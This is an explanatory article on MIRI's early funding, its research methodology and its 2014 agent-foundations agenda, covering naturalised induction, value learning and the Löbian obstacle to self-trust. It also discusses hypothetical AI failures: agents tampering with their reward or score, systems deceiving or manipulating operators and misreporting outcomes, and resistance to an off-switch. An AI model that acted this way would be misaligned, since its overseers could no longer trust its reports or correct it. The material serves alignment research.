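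A few rich donors paid for much of the early growth. In the year to February 2014 the programmer Jed McCaleb gave MIRI about $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP, a third of what it raised. Muehlhauser later wrote that the gift had let him advance the research programme faster than he had planned. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $100,000. MIRI asked its larger donors how they had first come across it, and about 35 replied. Yudkowsky's blog posts, part of the earlier outreach, had introduced 21 of them, and about half mentioned the new technical research as a reason for giving.

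Thiel stopped giving in 2015. That year an anonymous donor gave $219,000, and the Future of Life Institute made grants of about $167,000, the first part of a three-year award. At the end of the year MIRI (2015) planned to spend $1,825,000 in 2016. It spent less because it hired fewer people than it intended. In 2016 the computational biologist Blake Borgeson, who later joined the board, gave $300,000, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant. MIRI (2016) hoped these two gifts would help it double its research team again.

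Cryptocurrency prices rose sharply in 2017. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), gifts in cryptocurrency made up about 42% of the $5.85 million it raised that year. The largest, worth $1.01 million, came from an anonymous donor, and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about $765,000. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million. In total, MIRI raised nearly three times what it spent that year.

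Researchers were much harder to find. In 2015 MIRI aimed for a core team of about ten. In March 2017 it had only seven, and expected to reach ten within three or four months. It added four by the middle of the year, but the two departures left it with about nine. Soares had told donors in June 2015 that MIRI was short of talent, not money, and had expected this to change within about six months. MIRI later explained that work on agent foundations had required people whose "research taste" was extremely close to its own. Recruiting slowly through workshops and visits suited that requirement but limited how fast the institute could grow.

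In 2017 MIRI began new research that depended more on programming and experiments, and it found software engineers easier to recruit. It hired Liptrap, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years at Google. In 2015 Soares had named Liptrap among the people working other jobs in order to donate to MIRI. It also hired Tarleton, a former summer fellow who had been lead architect at a search start-up. MIRI tried out other candidates by training them as research engineers for a summer, and hired one of them. In December MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten more research staff over the next two years, most of them engineers.

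## Why did MIRI want solutions in principle first?

MIRI's researchers spent much of their time on methods that no real computer could run, because they wanted to find solutions in principle before they looked for practical ones. A solution in principle is a method that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein gave the reasons for this order briefly in the 2014 agenda, and Soares defended it at greater length in *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI 2015), published the following July.

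### The argument

1. Tests cannot cover situations that nobody foresaw. A system smarter than its makers will find plans they never imagined, so good behaviour in tests is not enough reason to trust it in the world.
2. Confidence therefore requires a formal understanding as well as test results. For Soares and Fallenstein this means a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve, and an explanation of why this particular system solves it.
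3. The explanation has to wait until someone has designed the system. The statement of the problem does not, so researchers can work on it now.
4. A good check on the statement is to try to write a program that would solve the problem on an unlimited computer. If nobody can, people probably still lack some of the concepts they need.

Both texts rely on an experiment from 2002 for the first step. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. One resulting circuit had no capacitors, which human designers consider essential. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed its test but would have failed in a room without a computer. If the researchers had tested designs on a simulated board, they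 would probably have left out radio waves, so the tests could not have shown that a circuit might use them.

Yudkowsky made the same point statistically in an October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, which MIRI published. If 1,000 draws from a barrel all succeed and the barrel stays the same, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. But 10,000 successes in simulation do not support the same inference about one attempt in the real world, because the conditions have changed. He expected superintelligence to change many conditions that nobody could have varied beforehand.

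Steinhardt answered that a system which repeated whatever had worked before, without checking its own robustness, would not be very capable. He and Amodei also doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might train with a neural network. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to put it inside a Friendly AI, as long as the learning algorithm was well understood and the module supplied beliefs and did not make decisions. He wanted rigour mainly in the parts that choose actions or rewrite the system, which is a narrower and more plausible demand than the first step suggests.

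### Poe, Shannon and chess

MIRI's favourite illustration was computer chess. The Mechanical Turk, a sensation of the 1830s, was supposedly a machine that played chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears could do arithmetic in Charles Babbage's calculating machine because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas a chess position does not determine the next move, and the opponent's free choice would disrupt any fixed sequence. Yudkowsky's essay *Unbounded analysis* calls this argument remarkably sophisticated for its time and "still entirely wrong".

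Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could play perfectly. It starts from the current position and lists every legal move, then every reply to each of those, and continues until every line of play has ended. The resulting tree is finite, because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The computer then works backwards from the final positions:

- If the player to move has at least one move to a position that is won for that player, the current position is won.
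- If every move leads to a lost position, the current position is lost.
- Otherwise it is a draw.

When the computer gets back to the start, it has computed which moves are best. It represents the opponent's freedom to choose, which Poe thought no machine could handle, as a set of branches.

No computer can build the whole tree, since there are something like 10^120 possible games. Shannon went on to methods a real machine could use, such as looking a few moves ahead and then counting the pieces. The count is an estimate of whether a search of the full tree would show the position to be won, lost or drawn. A player who is a queen ahead but about to be checkmated has a good count and a lost position, and an engineer who understands the tree can see that the estimate is wrong. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic without this understanding.

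Practical success took until 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It came after further ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Soares did not expect anyone to run MIRI's algorithms either, but he hoped they would supply the concepts that practical designers would need.

He also cited the work of Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Andrey Kolmogorov as precedents. Turing and Church developed the theory of computation before general-purpose computers existed. Kolmogorov gave probability theory firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes, and engineers can now use it to find some flaws in a system without running it. For example, a system that initially gives a hypothesis zero probability can never learn that the hypothesis is true. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) added Butler Lampson's simple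 models of covert channels, hidden routes by which information can leak out of a computer system. Lampson studied these channels two decades before anyone observed one in a real system.

These examples show that theory can come decades before practice and still be useful. But Soares listed only successes, so the examples do not show how often this happens. Chess was also an easier case because its rules and the meaning of a win were settled long before Poe wrote. Much of MIRI's work was an attempt to find the equivalents of these for an AI system acting in the real world.

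### What unlimited computing power would not solve

Soares looked for research problems by asking what people would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler, for example if they had a computer the size of Jupiter and a very simple goal.

Such a computer would make some tasks easy. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A limited version of AIXI, which considers only programs up to a certain length, would learn to answer very well. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably be to break into it and change the score.

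Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and the computer controls some robotic factories. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. But there is no box to supply a score, so the program has to work out from its model of the world how much diamond each plan would produce. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict what the agent will observe, and nobody knew how to find the carbon atoms in them, or how to keep track of "carbon" when the system discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. More computing power would not help with either problem.

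Soares concluded that AI had two types of open problem. Most researchers were looking for practical ways to do things they already knew how to do in principle, and he considered deep learning a powerful tool for this. MIRI worked on things nobody knew how to do even in principle.

This still left more problems than MIRI could study, so Soares and Fallenstein applied four tests. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress without a design for a smarter-than-human system. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they considered crucial for reliable software but which many people were already working on. It had to be focused on alignment rather than on making AI systems more capable in general. And it had to be one that people could not safely delegate to machines. An automated engineer with poor eyesight could still do good work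 on computer vision, and would usually have a reason to, but nobody could safely ask a system with reasons to deceive its operators to design one without such reasons.

Soares and Fallenstein admitted that some of the problems they selected did not clearly pass the third test. Progress on decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, for example, might help people build any intelligent system. Soares and Fallenstein argued that it would be especially useful for aligned ones, because designers need to know what good reasoning is before they can judge whether a practical shortcut is safe. That is a reason to expect some benefit for safety, but it does not show that the benefit would outweigh the help to everyone else. In 2015 Soares twice summarised the tests for a wider audience, and both times he left out the third and listed the other three.

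### Clarity before working systems

In 2016, before outside experts reviewed some of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky wrote a note on what progress in the field should look like. Soares (2016) published an extract in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Yudkowsky expected progress to consist mainly of "conceptual clarity", and he used the off-switch as an example.

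At first, people joke that an AI should have an off-switch, but that it might be dangerous to be the person holding it. Next, they recognise an open mathematical problem, which MIRI called utility indifference: how to give an agent goals that leave it no reason to care whether anyone presses the switch. Then someone solves this problem for an agent with unlimited computing power. Much later, someone finds a version that works with the machine-learning methods of the day.

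Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute made the first proposal for utility indifference. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found that it "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky still considered it a lot of progress, because a student who knows the proposal and its flaw will not build the switch in the obvious way and expect it to be safe. He thought any technique people could use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long. He took a difficult proof in a MIRI result as a sign that the researchers were still "flailing around" in a subject they did not understand.

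If Yudkowsky was right, the difficulty of MIRI's theorems is a poor measure of their value. But his standard is hard for an outsider to apply, since even a failed proposal can count as success. Still, a precise definition gives critics something fixed to examine. Hutter had specified AIXI completely, so when people pointed out that it would try to seize control of its reward, nobody could reply that he had meant something else.

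### Does theory have to come first?

Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has often come before theory, but argued that with AI some of the theory has to come first because mistakes could be catastrophic. They also worried that this theory would not be developed by default. People might build a superintelligent system out of heuristics they barely understood, and then be unable to align it.

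These reasons explain why theory would be desirable, but not why it would be achievable or whether the people building AI would use it. One reader of the agenda pointed out that engineers working on bridges and aircraft knew the basic laws of physics and still had to learn about materials and airflow by experiment. Soares agreed that experiments would be necessary, but thought that AI researchers did not yet have the equivalent of those basic laws.

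A similar argument took place in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *MIRI's Approach*. Soares recalled the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from hand-written databases with many improvised rules. Their designers could have decided that nothing more principled was possible. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which connect uncertain facts in a network, and these superseded a whole class of improvised methods. Jacob Cannell replied that the new models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others the improvised systems survived for decades, until neural networks began to replace them. Cannell's history weakens the example, because researchers had made neural networks work largely by trial and error. But Soares was mainly concerned with how to make AI systems safe, and Cannell's history is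 about how they became capable.

Another objection is that a solution in principle may stop working when it is approximated. When one of Open Philanthropy's advisers wrote that real agents would rely on heuristics, Soares answered that if the heuristics approximate something that would not work, they probably will not work well either. That is a reason to look for flaws in the ideal version, but it does not show that an approximation is safe whenever the ideal is. For example, an adviser reviewing another paper wrote that a method guaranteed to correct its mistakes eventually might still be confidently wrong when it runs out of computing time. Soares replied that he was not aiming for perfection, but using simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. When an outside reviewer objected that the same paper's method would take exponential time to run, he answered that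 MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms".

Assuming unlimited computing power can also direct attention to the wrong problem. A second commenter on Soares's post suspected that the diamond puzzle came from imagining an agent with one true model of the world, which it replaces when it learns better physics, whereas real agents would switch between several rough models. Soares had already answered a similar point by saying that one can always leave extra computing power unused. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, johnswentworth (2020) later argued more precisely that any solution to the real problem also solves the version with unlimited computing power, so the unlimited version cannot be harder. If it looks harder, someone has made a mistake. But he added that a problem is not necessarily hard just because one particular unlimited algorithm, such as Solomonoff induction,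 runs into it. It is a good candidate for a hard problem only if nobody knows a method that avoids it.

*Unbounded analysis* lists further risks. Nobody can run the code, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Researchers may also simplify away the part that matters. For instance, to study how an agent could trust its successor, they might assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. But then the agent has to be larger than its successor, which rules out the interesting case, where the successor is more capable. Yudkowsky proposes stating precisely what the model left out and requiring the next model to include it.

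An early reader of the agenda doubted that a useful theory of safety could exist before advanced AI did. The reader expected safety and capability to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that prototypes were valuable, but wrote that there were none yet and that it would be imprudent to neglect safety until there were. Other readers suggested starting from OpenCog's design. Soares thought it was too far from general intelligence for safety research on it to be much use later, because its designers seemed to be adding parts in the hope that it would eventually think.

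Soares and Fallenstein accepted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but they thought making no preparations was a larger risk. Their case for starting with theory was strongest while there was nothing to experiment on, and it weakened once researchers had language models, which are fairly general systems, to test. This did not resolve Yudkowsky's worry that a system might pass every test while it is weak and behave differently once it is much more capable.

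## What problems did the 2014 agenda set out?

MIRI published the first version of its agenda on 23 December 2014, as a technical report of about a dozen pages. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, asked three questions about AI systems smarter than people:

- How can people build an agent that reliably pursues its goals?
- How can they make sure that it cooperates when they correct their mistakes in its design?
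- How can they specify good goals for it?

The report covers six topics and states 14 "technical problems" and one philosophical problem, about what to do when one is unsure what is right. Four of the topics and eight of the technical problems belong to the first question, which Soares and Fallenstein called highly reliable agent design. They gave it the most space because it offered the most problems that people could start on immediately. They did not say it mattered most, and they called a solution to the value learning problem, part of the third question, "vital". In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) wrote that all other precautions exist to prevent disaster, but "it is value learning which could enable success".

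That paper was the last of the agenda's six companion papers, one for each topic, and appeared on 29 January 2015. In February MIRI added an annotated bibliography, in which it noted that these were not the only topics relevant to alignment.

### How the topics depend on one another

Realistic world-models concerns how an agent can learn about and pursue goals in a world that contains it. Such an agent is smaller than its world and cannot work out everything its hypotheses imply, so this topic needs a theory of logical uncertainty. Decision theory also needs a theory of logical uncertainty, because an agent comparing its options has to suppose that its own program gives an output it does not give. Vingean reflection, reasoning about an agent more capable than oneself, is an especially hard case of logical uncertainty. These four topics make up highly reliable agent design. Value specification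 draws on world-models, since the agent has to find the things people care about in its model of the world. It also needs corrigibility, the topic under the second question, because an agent that is still learning its goals may have a reason to stop the learning process.

### Learning about a world from inside it

To judge how well an agent would do in reality, a theorist needs a list of the worlds it might be in, a weight for each world, and a way to score the agent there. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explained how Solomonoff's work supplies all three for a predictor that watches a world from outside. The worlds are the programs of Solomonoff induction, with the same weights in favour of short ones. The score S(A, M) of a predictor A on a program M adds up, over all turns, the logarithm of the probability that A gave to the bit M then printed. With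 logarithms to base 2, a predictor that gave the correct bit a probability of 1/2 scores −1 for that turn, and one that gave it 9/10 scores about −0.15. The overall score is:

SI(A) = Σ 2^(−length of M) × S(A, M)

Solomonoff induction is the ideal method for this task. If A can also act and is scored on its total reward instead of its predictions, the formula becomes Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and AIXI is the ideal agent.

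Neither construction works for an agent that is part of its world. A Solomonoff predictor succeeds because it is larger than the world and contains every possible program, including the right one. Limiting its size does not help much. Suppose it can use only programs that take at most a million steps per bit. Running even two of the slowest takes about two million steps, so any world that contains the predictor also needs more than a million steps per bit. None of its programs is that slow, so it gives zero probability to its own existence.

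Soares called the problem of learning about the world from inside it **naturalised induction**. He did not solve it, but he showed that each part of Solomonoff's definition leaves a question open:

- *Which worlds are possible?* Almost no programs contain a given agent, and nobody had defined what it means for a program to contain one. The list must also include the real universe, even if present-day physics turns out to be wrong.
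- *How should the agent score?* It might build new sensors, or change the world to make it easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should count in its favour.
- *How much weight should each world get?* Simpler worlds should presumably count for more, but measuring simplicity requires a settled list of worlds.

He illustrated what the older theories leave out with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. But calculating produces heat, and the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. In AIXI, the environment receives only the agent's chosen outputs, so the effort of choosing them cannot affect the environment, and no environment in Legg and Hutter's measure can represent the game. A designer could patch this case by treating a long calculation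 as one more action, but would need to foresee every other way in which the machine's workings and the world might affect each other.

Soares and Fallenstein had said they chose tractable problems, but naturalised induction hardly fits that description, because Soares admitted that it was not yet clear how to approach its three questions. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote a conference paper on new variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. But the problem was still open when *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveyed the difficulties of agents that are part of their world. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, which covers some of the same material, lists naturalised induction among the unsolved problems.

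### Finding diamond in a changing picture of the world

A perfect predictor would still need goals. Because an agent like AIXI could tamper with its reward, Soares concluded that the agent's score should depend on what happens in the world. The agent then has to find the parts of its own model that correspond to the things its goal mentions. MIRI called this problem **ontology identification**, where an ontology is the set of basic things that a model contains.

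The diamond goal, which counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, shows the difficulty. Programmers inspect the agent's first model of the world and write a tool that finds these atoms in it. Once the agent discovers nuclear physics, atoms are no longer basic objects in its model, so the tool finds no carbon there.

Suppose the agent is now 99.9% sure of the nuclear model and gives the old one a probability of 0.1%. Plan A would fill a warehouse with diamond if the nuclear model is right and make none if the old one is. Plan B would make a single diamond, which for simplicity has one such carbon atom, but only if the old model is right. The tool counts zero for both plans under the nuclear model, so plan A has an expected score of 0 and plan B has 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The agent therefore chooses B. All its decisions now depend on what would happen under the old model, which it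 has almost completely rejected.

People do not have this trouble, because they can see that an atom with six protons is what they had been calling carbon. Nobody knew how to make a machine reliably match its old concepts to any new physics. Quantum mechanics makes this matching even harder because it creates many borderline cases. Peter de Blanc had raised the problem in a 2011 paper for the Singularity Institute.

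The later essay *ontology identification* separated this difficulty from naturalised induction. It describes an agent that runs on an impermeable computer of unlimited power and considers only hypotheses in which the universe is made of atoms as physicists understood them around 1900. The programmers can write a rule that counts the diamond in any such universe, but the agent's actual universe is not one of them.

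Soares suggested that the agent might keep its original labelled examples and reinterpret them whenever it found a better model. He also thought it would need models with several levels, since people seldom think about everyday objects as collections of atoms. He partly anticipated the objection, raised under his post that July, that real agents would switch between several rough models. Such an agent might lose track of diamond less easily, but it would still need a way to tell that "carbon" at one level is "six protons" at another.

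### Why not just write the goal down?

Diamond is an unusually easy goal to specify. For anything people want, Soares expected a short formula to miss something important. In 2001, Bill Hibbard had proposed training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent machine to produce as much of it as possible. Soares objected that the most efficient way to do this is to build huge numbers of tiny, happy-looking mechanical dolls. Hibbard's goal counts happy-looking figures regardless of their size or moral worth, so a machine that maximises the count will minimise both. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

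Programmers could add a rule that the happiness must come from real people. The machine might then drug them or, if another rule forbids drugs, stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each rule excludes only one method, and the machine uses the easiest one still allowed.

This argument assumes a machine that pursues its goal as far as it can. Soares noted in a footnote that a system with more limited aims might be safer. He called this a promising line of research but did not explore it further in the paper. If someone could build such a system, an imperfect goal would do less damage.

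### Learning values from examples

The **value learning problem** is how to build a system that learns what its operators want and then acts on it. A program can learn to recognise cats from labelled pictures. This system would similarly have to learn to classify outcomes, but it is hard to say what a labelled outcome is. If the labels refer to objects in the system's model, they may lose their meaning when the model changes, as in the diamond example. If they refer to what the system observes, the system must first work out which objects in the world they describe.

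The labels can also fit more than one goal. Soares retold a well-known parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden in woods. It did very well, even on pictures that its makers had held back from training, but failed on new ones. In both the training and held-back pictures, those with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day. The program had learned to detect the weather, and testing it on the held-back pictures could not reveal this.

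Suppose the programmers label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of pointless suffering as bad. "Happy people are good" fits every label, and so does "human-shaped things that look happy are good". More scenes of real people would fit both rules. Only a happy-looking doll labelled as worthless would distinguish the two, and the programmers might never think to include one. A more powerful learner would not resolve the ambiguity, because it would have the same labels.

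Soares wanted the system to find such gaps and ask about them. But a set of examples leaves countless things undecided, and the system might ask so many questions about details like wind and altitude that its programmers lost interest before it asked whether people need brains. People find it obvious which of these questions matters, and a system that understood people well could probably work this out too, so Soares considered having it model its operators and infer their preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had described in 2000, infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behavior.

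He thought this was a good start, but existing versions described preferences in terms of observations. If an operator asked a system to take a friend into hiding, the system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and use the money it saved to benefit the operator. That would be the better result if judged only by what the operator sees. A system might also manipulate people into wanting things that are easier to provide. Its designers cannot simply forbid it to influence people, because every question it asks influences them.

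Some goals are unclear even to the people who hold them, such as doing what they would want if they had more time to think. A system could search for moral arguments that would change their minds, but a very capable system might find arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Asking people whether such an argument is valid would not help much if it had already persuaded them. Soares considered this problem mostly philosophical and hard to work on at the time.

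The problems of ambiguous labels and mistaken inferences about people apply to ordinary machine learning as well as to MIRI's idealised agents, so this part of the agenda was easier for other researchers to use. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback, lists Soares's work and the 2017 version of the agenda among the many sources of its problem definitions.

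### From technical report to book chapter

MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of changes to its papers, records two later versions of the agenda. MIRI edited the text in June 2015 for a book, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, which came out in May 2017. It edited the text again in July 2016 and changed the title to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* explains that the new title was meant to distinguish the agenda from MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning. The new title describes a single approach to alignment, whereas the old one seemed to cover all of it.

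The wording also became more cautious:

| Subject | 2014 report | Retitled version |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter-than-human AI | Will clearly come one day, "barring catastrophe" | Will come if progress continues |
| Theory and practice | Crucial that "the theory come first" | Crucial that "certain theoretical insights" come first |
| Benefit to aligned systems | "Drastically easier" to design | "Markedly easier" to design |
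| Reluctance to start now | Looks like a "cognitive bias" | Remark removed |

Soares and Fallenstein also added that it was unclear whether anyone could fully solve the problems. They moved their reasons for choosing these problems from the end of the text to the beginning, and conceded that a more intuitive list might give more weight to constraining AI systems or to value learning. They renamed the section on value learning "Value Specification" but hardly changed its contents. These edits suit a text for academics who might doubt the whole project, and Soares had promised more engagement with such readers when he became director. The edits are not evidence that MIRI had lost confidence in the research. Some may date from June 2015, before the second agenda existed, and only the paper's title has a documented link to that agenda.

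The chapter kept all 14 technical problems, so part of it was out of date when the book appeared. It still described the search for good starting probabilities for mathematical statements as unfinished and did not mention logical induction, which MIRI had released eight months earlier.

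## Can a reasoner trust a successor that reasons like itself?

An AI system that builds an improved version of itself has to judge the new version before switching it on. It has to reason from the successor's design, because if it could work out what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than its parent. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this limit the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. The 2014 agenda's term for reasoning about a successor in this way is Vingean reflection.

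Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an AI general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement. But the AI general would run a whole war and would be useful because it finds strategies nobody expected, so nobody could check them all beforehand.

An agent cannot use the usual expected-utility calculation to decide whether to build a successor, because it would first have to work out all the successor's later choices, which the Vingean principle rules out. In *New report* (2015), which introduced the agenda's companion paper on this topic, MIRI favoured studying agents that use formal proofs. A proof can cover cases without checking each one. For example, a single proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even. MIRI considered such agents the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

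### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Suppose that version 1 installs an update only if it has a proof, in some formal system T, that the update is safe. Version 2 also acts only on proofs in T, and does nothing if it has none. Version 1 can try to justify installing version 2 as follows:

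1. Version 1 reads version 2's code and proves in T that version 2 takes an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. It needs to conclude that every action version 2 takes really is safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action that version 2 might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only for actions that it already proves safe.

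One possible action is to overwrite the file. If T proved "if T proves that overwriting the file is safe, then it is safe", T would also prove that overwriting the file is safe. Version 1 could avoid the general claim by proving each of version 2's possible actions safe in advance, but the Vingean principle rules this out for a smarter successor. So version 1 cannot approve version 2, even if the two have identical code, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

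The designers of version 1 do not have this problem. They believe that T proves only true things, so they can see that a program acting on its proofs is safe. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) wanted an agent to be able to justify its successor with the same argument that its designers had used to justify the agent. The designers reason outside T when they make this argument, and an agent that reasons within T cannot repeat it.

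In some systems, version 1 could easily avoid this problem by requiring every update to leave the proof checker and the replacement mechanism unchanged. People would then have to establish only once that the checker is sound. But the system could never improve the part of itself that decides which improvements to accept.

The obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which needs a proof before it rewrites itself. Fallenstein and Soares argued that such a machine cannot approve a successor that checks proofs in the same formal system. It also has trouble proving that any action is better than carrying on as it is, because it cannot prove that its formal system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the machine's future self might accept a proof of anything and happen to choose the best possible policy.

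### What goes wrong with too much trust

Logicians can extend T with the axiom that whatever the extended system proves is true, but the extended system is inconsistent because it proves its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares showed what this could mean in practice with an agent that wants a button to be pressed and does not care when or by whom. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since the button gets pressed either way, it concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. They called this the procrastination paradox.

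An agent that uses standard set theory, without the extra axiom, cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from accepting a bad argument. A good solution has to let an agent approve a sensible successor without letting it put off its task indefinitely. The informal argument about the button depends on the agent trusting its later reasoning enough, not on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares took this as a sign that the difficulty would arise outside formal logic too.

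### Weaker systems and longer chains

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T0 be standard set theory. T1 is T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent using T7 can prove that a successor using T6 is safe, because T7 includes the axiom that whatever T6 proves is true. That successor can then approve one that uses T5. The seventh successor uses T0, which has no axiom about a weaker system, so it cannot justify another successor in this way.

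A designer could start at T1,000,000 instead. One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers suggested something like this in 2016, and also proposed an agent that improves its components separately. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach without success. He accepted that a large finite amount of self-trust would treat the symptom. But MIRI was studying the obstacle because it showed that the best existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle reasoning about themselves, and starting from a larger number would not help it understand why.

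In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that approve very similar successors, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They had refined the work at MIRI's workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. The paper described the Löbian obstacle and technical ways to avoid it, but they acknowledged in the abstract that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. The paper covered deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and included only a very crude extension to probabilities and expected utility.

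One of its methods, "Marcello's waterfall", uses an endless chain of systems, each of which trusts the next. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a later MIRI summer workshop, an agent that uses this method procrastinates because it believes that its successor will achieve the goal, and each successor believes the same of the next.

Fallenstein found a safer chain in 2013. Each system in it proves only true statements and trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every time t, this checkable condition holds up to t", such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, so an agent cannot use this kind of trust to justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares showed that many goals can still fit. If an agent adds up rewards over time and gives later ones less and less weight, it can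 put the claim that one plan is at least as good as another into the required form. The agent can then justify any number of rewrites, but each new version must use a different system from its parent.

### Probabilities about probabilities

The probabilistic logic of 2013 was an attempt to get round the obstacle by replacing proof with degrees of belief. Paul Christiano brought the idea to the November 2012 workshop, and the other participants tested it. In the logic, each sentence φ has a probability P(φ), and the language can also express claims about P. The main rule is that for any fractions a and b:

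if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

So the system is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not of their exact values. This avoids the liar paradox that would otherwise arise from a sentence such as "this sentence has a probability below 50%". If the system gave that sentence 40%, it would be certain that the probability is below 50% and therefore that the sentence is true, which contradicts the 40%. If it gave 60%, it would be certain that the sentence is false, which is also a contradiction. Only 50% is consistent, because the system then cannot tell whether the exact value is 50% or very slightly less.

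MIRI presented this as a replacement for the truth predicate that Tarski had ruled out. Christiano and the others used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the rule, but they had no method for computing one. The logic was disappointing as a way past the Löbian obstacle, because Fallenstein showed in 2014 that it leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems do. When the workshop list was written, its author did not know if anyone had determined whether agents using the logic could approve their successors.

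### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein's idea of model polymorphism lets each version of a reasoner use the same test for its successor. It assumes that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual operations, such as taking all the subsets of a set. Such a cardinal would provide a model of set theory, a structure in which the axioms and everything that follows from them are true. This gives a reason to trust the proofs. But ordinary set theory, if it is consistent, cannot prove that such a cardinal exists.

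Suppose there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system installs an update only if it has a proof of this statement:

*For every number t, if there are t such cardinals, then this version and any updates it permits are safe for t updates.*

Someone can verify that version 1 is safe for three updates by assuming three cardinals. They must check version 1's own behaviour directly and show that each update it permits is safe for two more updates. Each permitted update comes with a proof that it is safe for two more if two cardinals exist. The third cardinal supplies a model in which two cardinals exist, so the proof's conclusion is true in that model. If the safety claim means the same inside the model as outside, the update is safe for two more updates.

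The argument uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so version 2 can use exactly the same argument for version 3. The designer therefore doesn't need to choose a maximum number of updates in advance. The whole argument still assumes that there are t nested cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a stronger assumption, which set theorists do use, provides a model in which this holds.

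According to the workshop list, model polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, and lets an agent approve a future version exactly like itself. An agent that cannot approve such a version and has a strict safety rule may want to destroy itself, because it cannot prove that it will stay safe. Agents that use the waterfall avoid that, but they want to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code. Yudkowsky was still dissatisfied with model polymorphism, because it lets an agent trust a later version only because that version has fewer updates left to cover.

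The list adds two tests of trust that have nothing to do with building something smarter:

- *Imitation.* An agent faces a difficult choice and sees that an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, has already worked out what to do. It should be able to save time by doing the same. With model polymorphism it cannot, because it trusts copies on future decisions but not on the present one.
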